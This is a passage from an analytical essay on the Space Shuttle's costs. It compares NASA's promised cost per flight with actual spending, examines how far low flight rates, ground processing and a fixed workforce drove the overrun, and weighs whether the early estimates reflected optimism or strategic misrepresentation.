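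Pielke had published a similar total in 2005. *Total Tally of Shuttle Fleet Costs Exceed Initial Estimates*, a news report, put it at $145 billion, or about $1.3 billion per flight. If those were 2004 dollars, like the budget projections he used, the cost per flight was about $1.5 billion in 2010 dollars. Six more years of flying had hardly changed the programme cost per flight. The same report gave an average of about $750 million per flight for the most recent five years of operations. Pielke also noted that NASA had Shuttle costs outside the programme's budget line, so a total taken only from that line would be too low.

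Hsu (2011), in *Total Cost of NASA's Space Shuttle Program*, reported that the total would reach $196.5 billion after the last three flights. This is exactly the sum of the $192 billion and three flights at $1.5 billion each. The programme cost per flight is a fair description of the past, but it includes the cost of developing the Shuttle, so multiplying it by future flights counts that spending twice. Pielke's table has an estimate of just under $1 billion for 2011, which would bring the total to $193 billion.

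### How a forecast from 1992 fared

The 2011 article also let Pielke and Byerly check a forecast they had made almost twenty years before. In 1992 they had used eight years of the Shuttle's costs and schedules to predict the period from 1991 to 2010:

| | Forecast | Actual |
|---|---|---|
| Flights per year | 8 | 4.7 |
| Spending per year, 2010 dollars | $6.2 billion | $4.7 billion |
| Cost per flight, 2010 dollars | about $800 million | about $1.0 billion |

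The predicted cost per flight was a fifth too low, which was more accurate than NASA's forecasts, and the actual cost fell in the middle of the predicted range. This accuracy was partly luck. The forecast overestimated the flight rate by 70 percent and spending by about 30 percent, and the two errors partly cancelled out. With the correct flight rate and the same error in spending, the predicted cost would have been about $1.3 billion per flight, a third too high.

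The Shuttle's annual costs fell in the 1990s. NASA cut operating costs by 12.3 percent after inflation between fiscal years 1992 and 1994. Total spending, including upgrades, fell from $6.9 billion in 1992 to $3.8 billion in 1998, in 2010 dollars. Pielke told Hsu that by 1990 the record was long enough to show that flight rates would not rise much and annual costs would not fall much, but he was right only about flight rates.

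### NASA's own figures in 2011

When the Shuttle retired, NASA's estimate of the total cost was $209 billion in 2010 dollars. Scientific American described this as the cost from development through retirement, while other press reports took it as the cost to the end of 2010. The cost per flight is $1.55 billion on the first reading and $1.58 billion on the second. NASA's total is 9 percent higher than Pielke and Byerly's. Costs outside the Shuttle's budget line or a different price index could explain the gap.

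NASA also had a much lower total of $115.5 billion, or about $860 million per launch. Mises Daily's *Was the Space Shuttle Worth It?* took this figure from the Wall Street Journal. The total is in then-year dollars, as is the $124 billion sum of Pielke's entries. Mises Daily compared the $860 million with an original promise of $7 million per launch. That promise is close to what NASA expected in December 1971, before it chose solid boosters, which cost less to develop.

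The lowest of NASA's figures in 2011 for the average cost of a launch was about $450 million. This was far below what the Shuttle's budget implied at the time. In fiscal year 2010, NASA spent $3.86 billion on the Shuttle and flew it three times, or $1.29 billion per flight. The $450 million figure fits the mid-1990s much better. In 1995 and again in 1996, NASA spent about $3.2 billion and flew seven times, or roughly $450 million per flight in the prices of those years. NASA may have kept quoting an old average, though a narrower definition of operating cost could also produce a similar figure.

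### What the promised $10.4 million counted

A fair comparison with 1972 has to count the same costs on both sides. In March 1972 NASA advertised a cost of $160 per pound of payload, compared with $900 to $5,600 for existing rockets. At the Shuttle's maximum load of 65,000 pounds, that is $10.4 million per flight. GAO found that this figure covered only the cost of launching the Shuttle and none of the $8.1 billion for acquisition.

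It is less clear whether the $10.4 million covered all the costs of flying or only the extra cost of one more flight. NASA's economic consultants, Heiss and Morgenstern, treated the cost per flight as roughly the same as recurring costs. They counted orbiters as an investment but spread the price of reusable boosters over the flights. NASA officials also told Staats that their later estimate, $16.1 million in 1975 dollars, covered all recurring costs of a standard flight, including staff.

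The totals also support reading the $10.4 million as an average operating cost, or something close to it. GAO put the cost of the whole launch system up to 1990 at $16.1 billion, in 1971 dollars. Subtracting acquisition leaves about $8.0 billion for operations. The 581 flights, at $10.4 million each, would come to $6.0 billion, or three-quarters of the operations total. By contrast, the marginal cost of a flight in 1993 was only 11 percent of the average. The remaining operations money may have been for the space tug and for the expendable rockets that NASA would still need while it introduced the Shuttle.

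### How far the cost exceeded the promise

At the rates in Pielke's table, $10.4 million in 1971 is about $46 million in 2010. With each flight's share of the acquisition cost, the promise comes to $24.3 million, or about $108 million in 2010 dollars. The table compares these promises with the main measures of what flights actually cost, in millions of 2010 dollars:

| Promise | Actual cost | Promised | Actual | Ratio |
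|---|---|---|---|---|
| Operating cost | Saving from cancelling one flight, 1993 | 46 | 63 | 1.4 |
| Operating cost | Average operating cost, 1991 | 46 | 520 | 11 |
| Operating cost | Average operating cost, 1993 | 46 | 588 | 13 |
| Operating cost | All spending per flight, 1982–2010 | 46 | 1,200 | 26 |
| Operating and acquisition cost | All spending per flight, 1971–2010 | 108 | 1,500 | 14 |

The ratio of 1.4 understates the overrun, because the promised cost included most fixed costs while the measured cost excluded all of them. A better comparison uses the price NASA set for the military in 1977, before the first flight. That price covered only items such as the tank and booster refurbishment, and was $12.2 million per flight in 1975 dollars, or about $42 million in 2010 dollars. The marginal cost in 1993 was about one and a half times as much.

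The ratio of 26, by contrast, overstates the increase, because the spending from 1982 to 2010 included orbiters and upgrades, which the promised cost left out.

The fairest comparison is between the promised and average operating costs per flight, and the average was 11 to 13 times what was promised. Dividing the whole $8.0 billion for operations in the 1972 plan by the 581 flights raises the promised cost to $13.8 million per flight and lowers the ratio to about nine or ten. For fiscal year 1991, NASA estimated that its eight flights had cost $358.1 million each in 1992 dollars.

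The fairest ratio for the programme as a whole is 14, which is also the best single answer. Both sides count development, vehicles and flying, so there is no need to decide which salaries are fixed or which upgrades count as operations. The ratio is still approximate. Using GAO's total of $16.1 billion for the launch system lowers it to about 12. But according to the breakdown Staats published, the $8.1 billion included $1.6 billion for the space tug, other upper stages and the military launch site. Pielke's total comes from NASA's budgets and probably leaves out at least the military site. Removing all $1.6 billion from the promised cost raises the ratio to about 15.

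The measured increase in cost also depends on the price index. GAO reported in 1991 that the average cost of a flight had risen sevenfold since NASA's forecast of June 1976. It used an inflation factor from NASA that converted the forecast of $16.1 million in 1975 dollars to $50.3 million in 1992 dollars. The economy-wide index that Pielke used gives only about $38 million, which would put the cost of the same flights at more than nine times the forecast.

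The cost per pound also depended on how full the Shuttle was. NASA assumed a full load on every flight to get its advertised figure of $160, but GAO found that the payloads in the 1972 plan would fill only about 12 percent of the Shuttle's capacity by weight. Dividing the whole $16.1 billion by the planned payload gave $3,500 per pound, more than the $3,100 for existing rockets. NASA complained that this calculation would "only further confuse the man-in-the-street", but it was a much better guide to the cost per pound than the $160 figure.

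According to Scientific American, the Shuttle carried 3.5 million pounds of cargo into orbit, or about 26,000 pounds per flight, more than three times the average load in the 1972 plan. At Pielke's total of $193 billion, each pound cost about $55,000 in 2010 dollars. This is 77 times the advertised price but only about three and a half times GAO's figure of $3,500, which equals $15,500 in 2010 dollars. The second ratio may really be somewhat higher, since the cargo total could include equipment that GAO did not count as payload. Still, it suggests that NASA made up for part of the shortage of flights by carrying much more on each one.

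## How much of the increase came from flying so seldom?

NASA's plan of March 1972 called for 581 flights in twelve years, or about 48 a year. The Shuttle never flew more than nine times in a year, in 1985, and it averaged about 4.5 flights a year from 1982 to 2010. NASA told GAO in 1991 that the low number of flights was the main reason each one cost so much more than forecast. This is largely true, but NASA's yearly spending was also more than twice what it had planned for ten times as many flights.

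### Dividing up the increase

At the promised $10.4 million each, 48 flights a year would have cost about $2.2 billion in 2010 dollars. Pielke's yearly table shows average spending of $5.3 billion a year from 1982 to 2010, or 2.4 times as much. NASA flew only one mission for every 10.8 planned. Multiplying 2.4 by 10.8 gives the 26-fold increase in the cost per flight.

It would be wrong to blame the whole factor of 10.8 on the shortage of flights, because the part of the planned cost that was not fixed should have fallen with them. The average-cost formula, F/n + v, gives the result for any assumed fixed share:

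increase from flying less = 10.8 × fixed share + (1 − fixed share)

| Share of planned cost that was fixed | Increase from flying less | Increase from spending more than the plan implied |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 5.9 times | 4.4 times |
| 90% | 9.8 times | 2.6 times |
| 100% | 10.8 times | 2.4 times |

The two factors in each row multiply to about 26. In 1985 the CBO assumed that half the cost was fixed, while NASA put the fixed share at about 90 percent in 1993, when it had far fewer flights to pay for. Half is a reasonable guess for the original plan. In NASA's 1976 estimate, the boosters and the tank made up about 41 percent of the cost of a flight, though the factories that made them had fixed costs too.

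One way to turn these factors into shares is to count doublings. A 26-fold increase is about 4.7 doublings. Flying less accounts for 2.6 of them (55 percent) if half the planned cost was fixed, and 3.4 (73 percent) if all of it was.

This calculation treats the promised $10.4 million as an average operating cost and compares it with totals that include upgrades and orbiters. The figures for 1993 allow a cleaner comparison of operating costs alone. The average operating cost that year was 13 times what NASA had promised. NASA flew seven times rather than 48, so the low flight rate can explain a factor of at most 6.9. The rest came from higher spending, as NASA paid about 1.8 times as much for seven flights as it had expected to pay for 48.

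Single years show how loosely spending followed the number of flights. The amounts are in 2010 dollars, and the costs per flight are approximate because Pielke gives spending by fiscal year and flights by calendar year:

| Year | Flights | Spending | Cost per flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1985 | 9 | $5.64 billion | $626 million |
| 1992 | 8 | $6.94 billion | $867 million |
| 1997 | 8 | $4.14 billion | $517 million |
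| 1999 | 3 | $3.87 billion | $1.29 billion |
| 2004 | 0 | $5.04 billion | – |
| 2010 | 3 | $3.86 billion | $1.29 billion |

Between 1997 and 1999 the number of flights fell by five but spending fell by only 6 percent, so the cost per flight rose to two and a half times its 1997 level. Spending fell by about $53 million for each of those five flights, close to the $63 million that NASA expected to save by cancelling one in 1993. The two figures are close partly by luck, because other parts of the budget were changing too.

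### The work between flights

According to NASA's *Lessons Learned* (1992), the original plan was for 6 flights in the first year, 15 in the second, 24 in the third and 60 a year by the sixth, with each orbiter ready to fly again in 14 days. By the end of 1985 the average turnaround was 67 days, according to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board. It became much longer after the loss of Challenger. GAO found an average of about 160 days for 13 flights up to June 1991, and the fastest took 110.

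These delays greatly reduced the number of flights the fleet could make. If each mission lasted a week, an orbiter with a 14-day turnaround could fly 17 times a year. With a 160-day turnaround it could fly about twice, so four orbiters could make eight or nine flights a year at best. GAO used NASA's schedule and its usual delays to calculate a limit of seven or eight.

Most of the time went on work in the hangar, where technicians checked, repaired and refurbished every major system. They replaced missing or damaged tiles and waterproofed all of the roughly 24,000 on the orbiter. They inspected the bearings and turbines in the main engines after each flight and replaced them after every third. The pods that held the manoeuvring rockets needed refurbishing after every fifth flight, and NASA allowed another 28 days for this. It also planned to take each orbiter out of service every three years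 for 188 days of structural inspection, modification and preparation for the next flight.

NASA added much of this work after losing Challenger. It increased the number of items it classed as critical from 1,350 to about 3,900, and the number it analysed for possible failures from about 5,000 to 15,000. As a result, the time an orbiter spent in the hangar nearly doubled. NASA later trimmed the checks, but one review saved only 11 days and the next at most five.

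Unexpected problems made the delays worse. Work on the 13 flights took an average of 45 days longer than planned, and in 1990 hydrogen leaks delayed Columbia by 200 days and Atlantis by 144. NASA met its goal of 60 days in the hangar for one flight of Atlantis in 1991, but the manager in charge said his team could not keep up that effort for long.

Better management could have saved some time, but the Shuttle's design made much of the work unavoidable. McCleskey (2005), an engineer at NASA's Kennedy Space Center, used recorded maintenance times to trace both the work and the infrastructure supporting it to features of the design.

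### Orbiters, spare parts and simulators

In 1985 NASA was still aiming for 24 flights a year by 1990. According to AmericaSpace's *Missed Warnings* (2018), that would have required six or seven orbiters, but NASA had four. The Congressional Budget Office's *Setting Space Transportation Policy for the 1990s* (1986) supports this estimate, as it assumed that each orbiter could fly three or four times a year, whereas NASA had assumed six before the accident. At the CBO's rate, the 48 flights a year in the 1972 plan would have needed 12 to 16 orbiters.

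But at the time, other parts of the system limited the flight rate more than the number of orbiters did. The Rogers Commission's *Report of the Presidential Commission on the Space Shuttle Challenger Accident* found that nine flights had already strained the system in 1985, and that NASA probably could not have flown the 15 it had scheduled for 1986. NASA's two crew-training simulators were out of date, needed constant attention, and could support only 12 to 15 flights a year.

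Spare parts were even scarcer. By the spring of 1986 NASA should have had 50,000 items in stock, but only 32,000 had arrived. Technicians therefore took parts from one orbiter to fit in another, which doubled the work and risked damaging both vehicles. Before Challenger's last flight they had taken 45 of about 300 required parts from other orbiters. An official at Kennedy thought the shortage would have brought the programme to its knees that spring.

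The shortage of spares resulted from a false economy. In October 1985 managers asked for $285 million for spares and related support, and NASA cut the request by $83 million. In an example given by the Rogers Commission, postponing $11.2 million of purchases in 1986 would have meant spending the same amount in 1987 and another $21.6 million in 1988.

NASA also made the schedule harder to keep by letting customers change their plans. When the owner of one communications satellite asked for a later launch, NASA had to rearrange the cargo of four flights. A change made five months before launch could increase the resources needed by about 30 percent. Some contract employees at Kennedy worked 72 hours a week or more, and fatigue contributed to a serious mistake with the liquid oxygen supply less than five minutes before a planned launch in January 1986.

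The factory that made the external tanks could produce up to 24 a year, half as many as the 1972 plan required. NASA never needed close to 24. The factory was making 12 a year by 1986 and four a year from 1987.

After the accident NASA kept lowering its target, to 16 flights a year in 1986, then to 14, and to 12 in January 1990. In February 1991 it lowered the target to ten because the OMB wanted to limit NASA's budget. The OMB had at first proposed an amount that would have paid for only about eight. The low flight rate was therefore partly a result of high costs as well as a cause of them.

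### Fewer customers than expected

NASA would have struggled to fill 48 flights a year even if it could have flown them. The CBO converted all the launches in the market that the United States traditionally served, including those on expendable launchers, into full Shuttle loads of 50,000 pounds. They averaged 7.5 loads a year from 1970 to 1985.

In 1979 NASA predicted that the market would need 44 Shuttle loads in 1985, but it lowered the forecast to 39 in 1980, 22 in 1983 and 14 in early 1985. The actual number was just over 12. Some of the reduction reflected doubts about how often the Shuttle could fly. But customers who still needed a launch could have ordered expendable rockets in 1983, so at least part of the expected demand never existed.

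The CBO gave several reasons for these errors. Potential customers underestimated their own technical and financial difficulties. The military assumed its satellites would wear out much sooner than they did. NASA assumed it would have enough money to use all the capacity it planned, although Congress regularly gave it less. Robert Thompson, who ran the Shuttle programme during its development, said in a 2011 story carried by Michigan Public that some early cost projections were based on an unrealistically high number of missions.

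The 1972 plan seems to have exaggerated the number of flights much more than the amount of cargo. By GAO's figure of about 12 percent of capacity, the planned payloads would have weighed about 380,000 pounds a year, or between seven and eight of the CBO's full loads. That is almost exactly what the market later launched in an average year. The comparison is rough, because GAO's figure may leave out the rocket stages that take satellites to higher orbits.

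After the Challenger accident, the Shuttle lost many of its customers. In August 1986 President Ronald Reagan announced that it would stop launching commercial satellites. NASA had 44 commercial orders waiting at the time. The military moved most of its payloads to expendable launchers, a shift that had begun before the accident, when the Air Force ordered ten large rockets that could each carry a full Shuttle load. Congress then paid for 13 more. NASA's *Implementation of the Recommendations* lists such decisions among the steps that reduced the need for Shuttle launches. By 1991, about 80 percent of the payloads scheduled for the Shuttle before the accident had moved to other rockets or lost their place.

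Losing these customers probably did little to lower the flight rate afterward. As of 1991, NASA had never flown as many flights as it planned for any year, so it still had more missions than it could fly. Slow work on the ground kept the rate to about eight flights a year. Without that limit, demand would have been the next constraint, since the CBO's forecasts for 1986 to 2000 averaged 10.5 to 16.5 loads a year for all types of launcher.

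### What the accidents cost

The loss of Challenger grounded the Shuttle for 32 months. According to the Columbia Accident Investigation Board, a White House advisory committee estimated in 1992 that the recovery had cost the country $12 billion, including the construction of Endeavour. If that figure was in 1992 prices, it equals about $17 billion in 2010 dollars, or about $130 million for each of the Shuttle's 135 flights.

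Spending rose while the fleet was grounded and peaked in 1987. After the loss of Columbia, spending rose from $3.8 billion in 2003 to $5.6 billion in 2005. NASA flew the shuttle once in 2003, not at all in 2004, and once in 2005.

A simple way to estimate the effect of the accidents is to leave out 1986–88 and 2003–05, when NASA spent $35 billion and made six flights. In the other years from 1982 to 2010, it averaged 5.4 flights a year at about $960 million each, compared with $1.2 billion for the whole period. The accidents therefore account for about a fifth of the average cost per flight. Without those years, a flight still cost 21 times what NASA had promised. This method misses some lasting effects, such as the extra inspections after Challenger, so the true share is probably larger.

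### Why the payroll did not shrink with the flights

The Columbia Accident Investigation Board wrote that the Shuttle needed a "standing army" to keep it flying. In 1993 the programme employed 30,091 people, of whom 26,310 worked for contractors. Of the contractor staff, about 9,200 worked for the Kennedy centre, which prepared and launched the vehicles, and 9,300 for the Marshall centre in Alabama, which managed the contracts for the engines, boosters and tanks. Another 7,500 worked for the Johnson centre in Houston, which planned and controlled the flights and trained the crews.

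NASA needed a full set of specialists for each of these jobs even if it flew only a few times a year. It could not easily dismiss them after one flight and hire them back for the next. When it moved the contract staff in Houston to a single company in January 1986, many workers in some important areas chose not to transfer, and NASA expected that training enough replacements would take until the summer. NASA also kept planning for more flights than it made, which gave it a reason to keep people it was not fully using.

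Even spending on spare parts depended little on the number of flights. Before one mission, Columbia's systems ran for about 17,000 hours on the ground, compared with 1,700 hours in flight, and many parts failed during the ground tests. When NASA missed a planned flight, it cut the budget for spares and repairs by only $3.7 million. In fiscal year 1999, it postponed two flights and saved $32 million, or $16 million per flight.

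Factories had the same problem. In 1990 NASA asked the maker of the external tank to deliver the same number of tanks over a longer period. This added about $240 million to the contract because the staff and buildings would be in use for longer. NASA officials pointed out that most of this was fixed cost that they would have paid anyway under the next contract. They admitted that the slower pace had also made production less efficient, but could not say by how much.

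NASA repeated the mistake with a planned new rocket motor. It ordered a factory that could make 16 sets a year when it needed only 11. Congress later cancelled the motor.

### The savings of the 1990s

The payroll did not fall automatically with the number of flights, but NASA cut it by changing its working methods. By 2002 the workforce had fallen 42 percent from its 1993 level, to 17,462. According to GAO (1995), NASA reduced contract labour for Shuttle operations from the equivalent of 19,556 people to 15,902 between fiscal years 1992 and 1994, while making the same number of flights. It stopped changing designs, automated some tasks and eliminated unnecessary paperwork.

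The cost of a flight fell 40 percent, from $867 million in 1992 to $517 million in 1997, though the Shuttle flew eight times in both years. NASA could therefore make flights considerably cheaper without flying more often. Some of the saving had little to do with efficiency, because it came from dropping upgrades and completing Endeavour. NASA also moved about $243 million of yearly costs to other parts of its budget in 1995. If Pielke's figures follow the Shuttle's budget line, that change explains about an eighth of the fall in spending.

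In March 1995 a committee led by Christopher Kraft, a veteran of NASA's early spaceflights, advised NASA to hand most Shuttle operations to one company and supervise it less closely. The committee called the Shuttle mature and "about as safe as today's technology will provide". NASA was then managing 86 contracts with 56 firms. In 1996 it gave many of them to United Space Alliance, a company owned by Lockheed Martin and Rockwell. United Space Alliance could keep 35 percent of any savings.

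Supporters expected the arrangement to save $500 million to $1 billion a year by the early 2000s. By one estimate, it saved a little over $1 billion in its first six years combined. The savings fell short partly because Marshall and its contractors successfully resisted giving up their own contracts.

Many people thought the cuts were dangerous. NASA's Aerospace Safety Advisory Panel wrote that calling the Shuttle mature "smacks of a complacency which may lead to serious mishaps". José Garcia, a senior engineer at Kennedy, wrote to President Bill Clinton objecting to NASA's plans to stop having government engineers check the contractors' work. He conceded that having two sets of engineers was expensive but thought it was the main reason for the Shuttle's success. The director of Kennedy threatened to resign over the loss of staff.

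GAO found that four studies had seen no harm to safety from the cuts up to then, but noted that nobody could measure safety directly. It also warned in 1995 that the cuts had made launch delays more likely, which could offset some of the savings. NASA's own review team later found that the smaller operation had saved significant money without a major incident, but that it had serious problems NASA had to fix. The team told NASA to stop treating the Shuttle as an ordinary operational vehicle and to reduce the upheaval among its workers.

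By early 2000 NASA had accepted that it had cut too many staff and began hiring again. The Columbia Accident Investigation Board later traced the loss of Columbia partly to the budget pressure and upheaval of the 1990s. This suggests that some of the decade's savings reduced safety, though it does not prove that a larger workforce would have prevented the accident.

### Would more flights have made the Shuttle cheap?

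More flights would certainly have made each one cheaper. In 1993 the marginal cost of a flight was about $63 million in 2010 dollars, and the fixed cost was about $3.7 billion a year. If NASA could have flown more often without raising the fixed cost, the average operating cost would have been as follows:

| Flights per year | Average operating cost per flight |
|---|---|
| 7 (actual) | $588 million |
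| 10 | $430 million |
| 24 | $216 million |
| 48 | $140 million |

Even at 48 flights a year, each flight would have cost three times the promised $46 million. Most of the improvement in the table is also unrealistic. NASA might have reached ten flights a year with its existing staff and vehicles, but 24 or 48 would have required many more technicians, simulators and orbiters. At the 1986 price of a replacement orbiter, $3.9 billion in 2010 dollars, another eight to twelve would have cost $31–47 billion, or $53–80 million for each of 581 flights. A large order might have lowered the price, but NASA would also have had to maintain the larger fleet.

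Flying seven times as often, with the small loads planned in 1972, would have reduced the cost per pound of cargo by only about a fifth. The 1972 plan assumed an average load of about 7,900 pounds, which would have cost about $18,000 per pound at $140 million per flight. The Shuttle actually carried much larger loads, which cost about $23,000 per pound at the operating cost of 1993.

Accidents would have made it impossible to sustain 48 flights a year. The Shuttle program lost two orbiters in 135 flights, and at that loss rate a fleet making 48 flights a year would have lost one about every 17 months. After each of the two losses, NASA needed more than two years to resume flying.

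## Were the low estimates honest mistakes?

NASA's forecast of the operating cost per flight was too low by a factor of about ten or more, but its forecast of the development cost was too low by only 15 to 30 percent. A good explanation has to account for both errors. Scholars have offered three explanations, which differ on what NASA's staff believed and on which forecasts should have been least accurate.

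### Three explanations

Optimism bias is a sincere tendency to underestimate costs and overestimate benefits. In 1979 the psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky described one form of it, the planning fallacy, in which people predict how a project will go by imagining its plan unfolding and pay too little attention to how similar projects turned out. Prince (2023), who estimated costs at NASA for almost 31 years, applies Kahneman's later work to the agency in *The Psychology of Cost Estimating*. Estimators asked to predict a cost often judge how convincing the plan is instead, without noticing. If optimism explains the Shuttle's low estimates, NASA's private forecasts should match its public ones, and the errors should be largest where engineers had the least experience.

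Strategic misrepresentation means deliberately shading an estimate to win approval or a contract. The best-known proponent of this explanation for low estimates is Bent Flyvbjerg, a Danish scholar of large projects. *Underestimating Costs in Public Works Projects* (Flyvbjerg, Holm and Buhl, 2002) examined 258 transport projects worth $90 billion and concluded that error could not explain the low estimates. It argued that honest errors should fall on both sides of the true cost and shrink as forecasters learn, but almost nine in ten estimates were too low, and they had not improved in 70 years. This argument works better against random error than against optimism, which also pushes estimates in one direction. If the Shuttle estimates were misrepresented, the people who presented them would have privately doubted them, and the largest errors would be in the figures that helped most to win approval.

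John Logsdon, a historian of space policy, blames the way the government made the decision. He made this argument in *Science* in May 1986, four months after the loss of Challenger, and the Planetary Society's *Was the Space Shuttle a policy failure?* (2023) discusses it. In his account, the OMB's spending limits drove the design, and NASA promised something to every possible user to gain support. Once NASA had its approval, no senior government official made sure that it could keep those promises. If he is right, NASA should have done well on the costs that the OMB limited and badly on the later ones, for which nobody was responsible.

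### The development estimate

In its memorandum to Nixon of 2 December 1971, the OMB wrote that NASA had underestimated the development cost, "perhaps by 50%". It was referring to both the original two-stage Shuttle, at $10–12 billion, and a newer $6 billion design that could carry the same payloads. If the OMB meant that the newer design would cost 50% more, it expected a cost of about $9 billion. The Shuttle that NASA built cost between $5.9 billion and $6.7 billion in 1971 dollars, so the warning was too pessimistic.

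The memorandum gives operating costs of $5–30 million per launch, with no similar warning in the passages that Heppenheimer reproduces in the National Space Society's edition of his history. The average operating cost in 1993 was about $133 million in the same prices, far above the estimate the OMB had relayed. The estimate that the OMB had doubted turned out to be nearly right.

NASA made it difficult for the OMB to check either figure. William Lilly, NASA's budget chief, said in a 1983 interview that his attitude to the OMB's analysts was "you can't do your job if I don't let you in the Agency". His staff also wrote studies meant to make the analysts look biased and ignorant to their own boss, and he refused one request from William Niskanen, who ran the OMB's evaluation division. This fits strategic misrepresentation, but controlling information is different from inventing numbers, and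 Lilly seems to have sincerely believed that the analysts were wrong. The OMB was not neutral either. In a 2005 lecture published by MIT OpenCourseWare, Logsdon described how its staff used leaks from industry and constantly changing demands to try to kill the Shuttle.

Some contractors shared the OMB's suspicions. Donald Rice, the OMB official who wanted a smaller Shuttle, recalled that people in industry feared another "C-5A debacle". The C-5A was an Air Force transport aircraft with a notorious cost overrun.

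Robert Thompson, who managed the Shuttle programme during development, gave the strongest defence of the estimate. He told the Columbia Accident Investigation Board on 23 April 2003 that the overrun was a myth (the transcript is on NASA's history site). He said NASA had told Nixon that, if everything went perfectly, it could build the Shuttle for $5.15 billion in 1971 dollars and fly it by 1979. It had also advised him to allow another $1 billion and 18 months for the problems that always arise. According to Thompson, the OMB took the lower figure and the earlier date and refused to budget for contingencies.

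Thompson was speaking more than thirty years later, and some details do not fit the records. He dated the letter with these figures to December 1971, but NASA was then quoting about $5.5 billion and did not arrive at $5.15 billion until March. His account also conflicts with NASA's plan for a first launch in 1978. He may have merged two rounds of negotiation. Still, budget officials often refuse to fund unspecified problems, and if that happened here, a reasonable estimate became a low one because of a budget rule.

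Much of the scholarly dispute over Flyvbjerg's work is also about where to start measuring. In *Debunking Fake News in a Post-Truth Era* (2018), Peter Love and Dominic Ahiaga-Dagbui objected that he measured overruns from estimates made before engineers had settled the design. They attributed much of the later growth to changes in scope, or what the builders had to deliver. Measuring from the award of the construction contract gives smaller overruns. Flyvbjerg, Ansar and colleagues replied the same year in *Five Things You Should Know About Cost Overrun*. They argued that the right baseline is the estimate officials had when they decided to build, because they relied on it. They accepted that scope changes raise costs, but said these changes are so common that forecasters should allow for them.

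The choice matters for the Shuttle's development cost. The table uses the lower and higher figures for the final cost, in 1971 dollars:

| Baseline | Overrun if the final cost was $5.9 billion | Overrun if it was $6.7 billion |
|---|---|---|
| $5.15 billion, NASA's estimate of March 1972 | 15% | 30% |
| $5.5 billion, its estimate when Nixon approved the project | 7% | 22% |
| $6.15 billion, Thompson's figure with the contingency | −4% | 9% |

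Under Flyvbjerg's rule, the estimate to use is the $5.5 billion one, because Nixon approved the Shuttle in January 1972. His critics could fairly answer that NASA then changed the boosters, so the estimate described a different vehicle. But scope changes also made the Shuttle's cost growth look smaller, because NASA dropped tests and delivered a less capable vehicle than it had promised.

None of these overruns is unusual for NASA. Prince reports that costs grew on 84 percent of 156 NASA projects, and by half or more on almost 30 percent. Ordinary optimism and the refusal of a contingency reserve are enough to explain the low development estimate.

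### The flight rate

The estimate of cost per flight is harder to defend, because no reasonable baseline removes its tenfold error. At the hearing, Logsdon, a board member, had to ask Thompson about it twice. Thompson replied that Mathematica, NASA's economic consultants, had found that flying the Shuttle more often made each flight cheaper, so they "added as many flights as they could". But, he said, "anyone reasonably knew you weren't going to fly 50 times a year". NASA had left room for the tank factory to expand to 24 tanks a year, but never expected more than 10 or 12 flights a year.

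Thompson's testimony is the best evidence that NASA misrepresented the cost of a flight. If NASA's managers believed in 1972 that the Shuttle would fly only 10 to 12 times a year, they had good reason to know that the economic case failed, because Mathematica's break-even rate was 25 to 30 flights a year. The lower rate would also have raised the cost per flight from the promised $10.4 million to about $26–30 million, assuming that half the planned cost was fixed and every other assumption was correct.

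Thompson's recollection is not conclusive, because he knew by 2003 how rarely the Shuttle had flown, which may have coloured his memory of what people expected. He was also unfair to Mathematica. Logsdon said in his lecture that the Aerospace Corporation had compiled the list of missions and given it to Mathematica. He called it "everybody's wish list" of payloads that nobody had funded. Mathematica had warned of this weakness in its own report.

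NASA also behaved as though it expected to fly often. The fixed prices it offered customers in 1977 depended on frequent flights, and in 1985 it was still aiming for 24 a year. If NASA had privately expected only 10 or 12, it would have been committing itself to prices and targets it knew were unrealistic. But low prices also helped attract the customers that NASA's forecasts required, so the offer does not prove that NASA believed those forecasts.

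A forecast can also mislead without anyone lying. Satellite users listed what they would like to launch, the Aerospace Corporation combined the lists, Mathematica priced the total, and NASA presented the savings. Each could say that someone else had supplied the doubtful part of the calculation.

Thompson's own forecast was also too high. The 1972 plan had four to five times as many flights a year as the 10 to 12 he thought realistic, and NASA averaged only about 4.5. If his account is right, misrepresentation explains most of the shortfall in flights, and optimism seems to explain the rest.

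Thompson also admitted that the low figures, which he said "were never real," left out much of the cost of owning a Shuttle. NASA had been choosing between designs, so it counted only the costs that differed between them. It left out the cost of a control centre, for example, because every design needed one.

Leaving out shared costs is a sound way to compare designs, but it is misleading to present the result as the price of a flight. It is unclear how far Thompson's remark applies to the $10.4 million, because he was describing studies that began in 1970. Including the control centre alone would not have changed the figure much, since all flight operations support made up less than a fifth of NASA's 1976 estimate. The unrealistic flight rate lowered the figure far more than this omission did.

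A 2011 article in City Journal took Thompson's testimony as confirmation that NASA had fudged its numbers, and compared the Shuttle to the transport projects that Flyvbjerg studied. It quoted Thompson's remarks about flight rates but left out his defence of the development estimate. The article also cited a 1980 comment by Jerry Gray, an early member of the Shuttle's technical team, that first you have to get the horse and then you decide where to ride him. The comment suggests that winning approval came before deciding what the Shuttle was for, but it does little to show whether anyone falsified a cost.

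### Whether the savings persuaded the White House

Nixon probably did not need to believe in cheap flights to approve the Shuttle. At a meeting in January 1972, he asked Fletcher, NASA's administrator, whether it was a good investment, and agreed that it was because it was supposed to cut the cost of spaceflight to a tenth. According to Heppenheimer, Nixon added that the nation would have to build the Shuttle even if it were not a good investment.

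Logsdon thinks Nixon had in effect made the decision months before. Caspar Weinberger, the OMB's deputy director, had sent him a memo opposing a staff proposal to end human spaceflight. Weinberger feared that cancelling Apollo flights and starting nothing new would confirm a growing belief that America's best years were over. Nixon wrote on the memo, "I agree with Cap."

NASA was open about its other reasons for wanting the Shuttle. On 22 November 1971 it sent the White House a summary of its case. It argued first that Americans had to be kept in space, then that the Shuttle was the only meaningful new programme for astronauts, that it was a necessary step for science, the military and international relations, that its cost and complexity had halved in six months, and that it would create jobs. Cheap launches were not among these five main points. NASA told GAO much the same in 1973.

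But the OMB had demanded an economic case. Logsdon says this was the first time the White House had used cost-benefit analysis to set budgets, and that the OMB chose a 10 percent discount rate partly because it expected the Shuttle to fail the test. He calls the resulting analysis "voodoo economics" and thinks most people involved in the decision recognised it as such.

The president's science advisers had doubts. A panel under Alexander Flax, who ran a defence research institute, concluded in 1971 that savings on uncrewed missions could not justify the Shuttle, which would have to be worth building for its new abilities and for national prestige. The panel recommended delaying the decision by a year or more. The White House approved the Shuttle despite this independent advice not to rely on the savings.

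Misleading figures could do more harm outside the White House. NASA's January 1972 press package did not mention Flax's doubts, and Congress had never reviewed the planned missions in detail.

### The work of reusing a spacecraft

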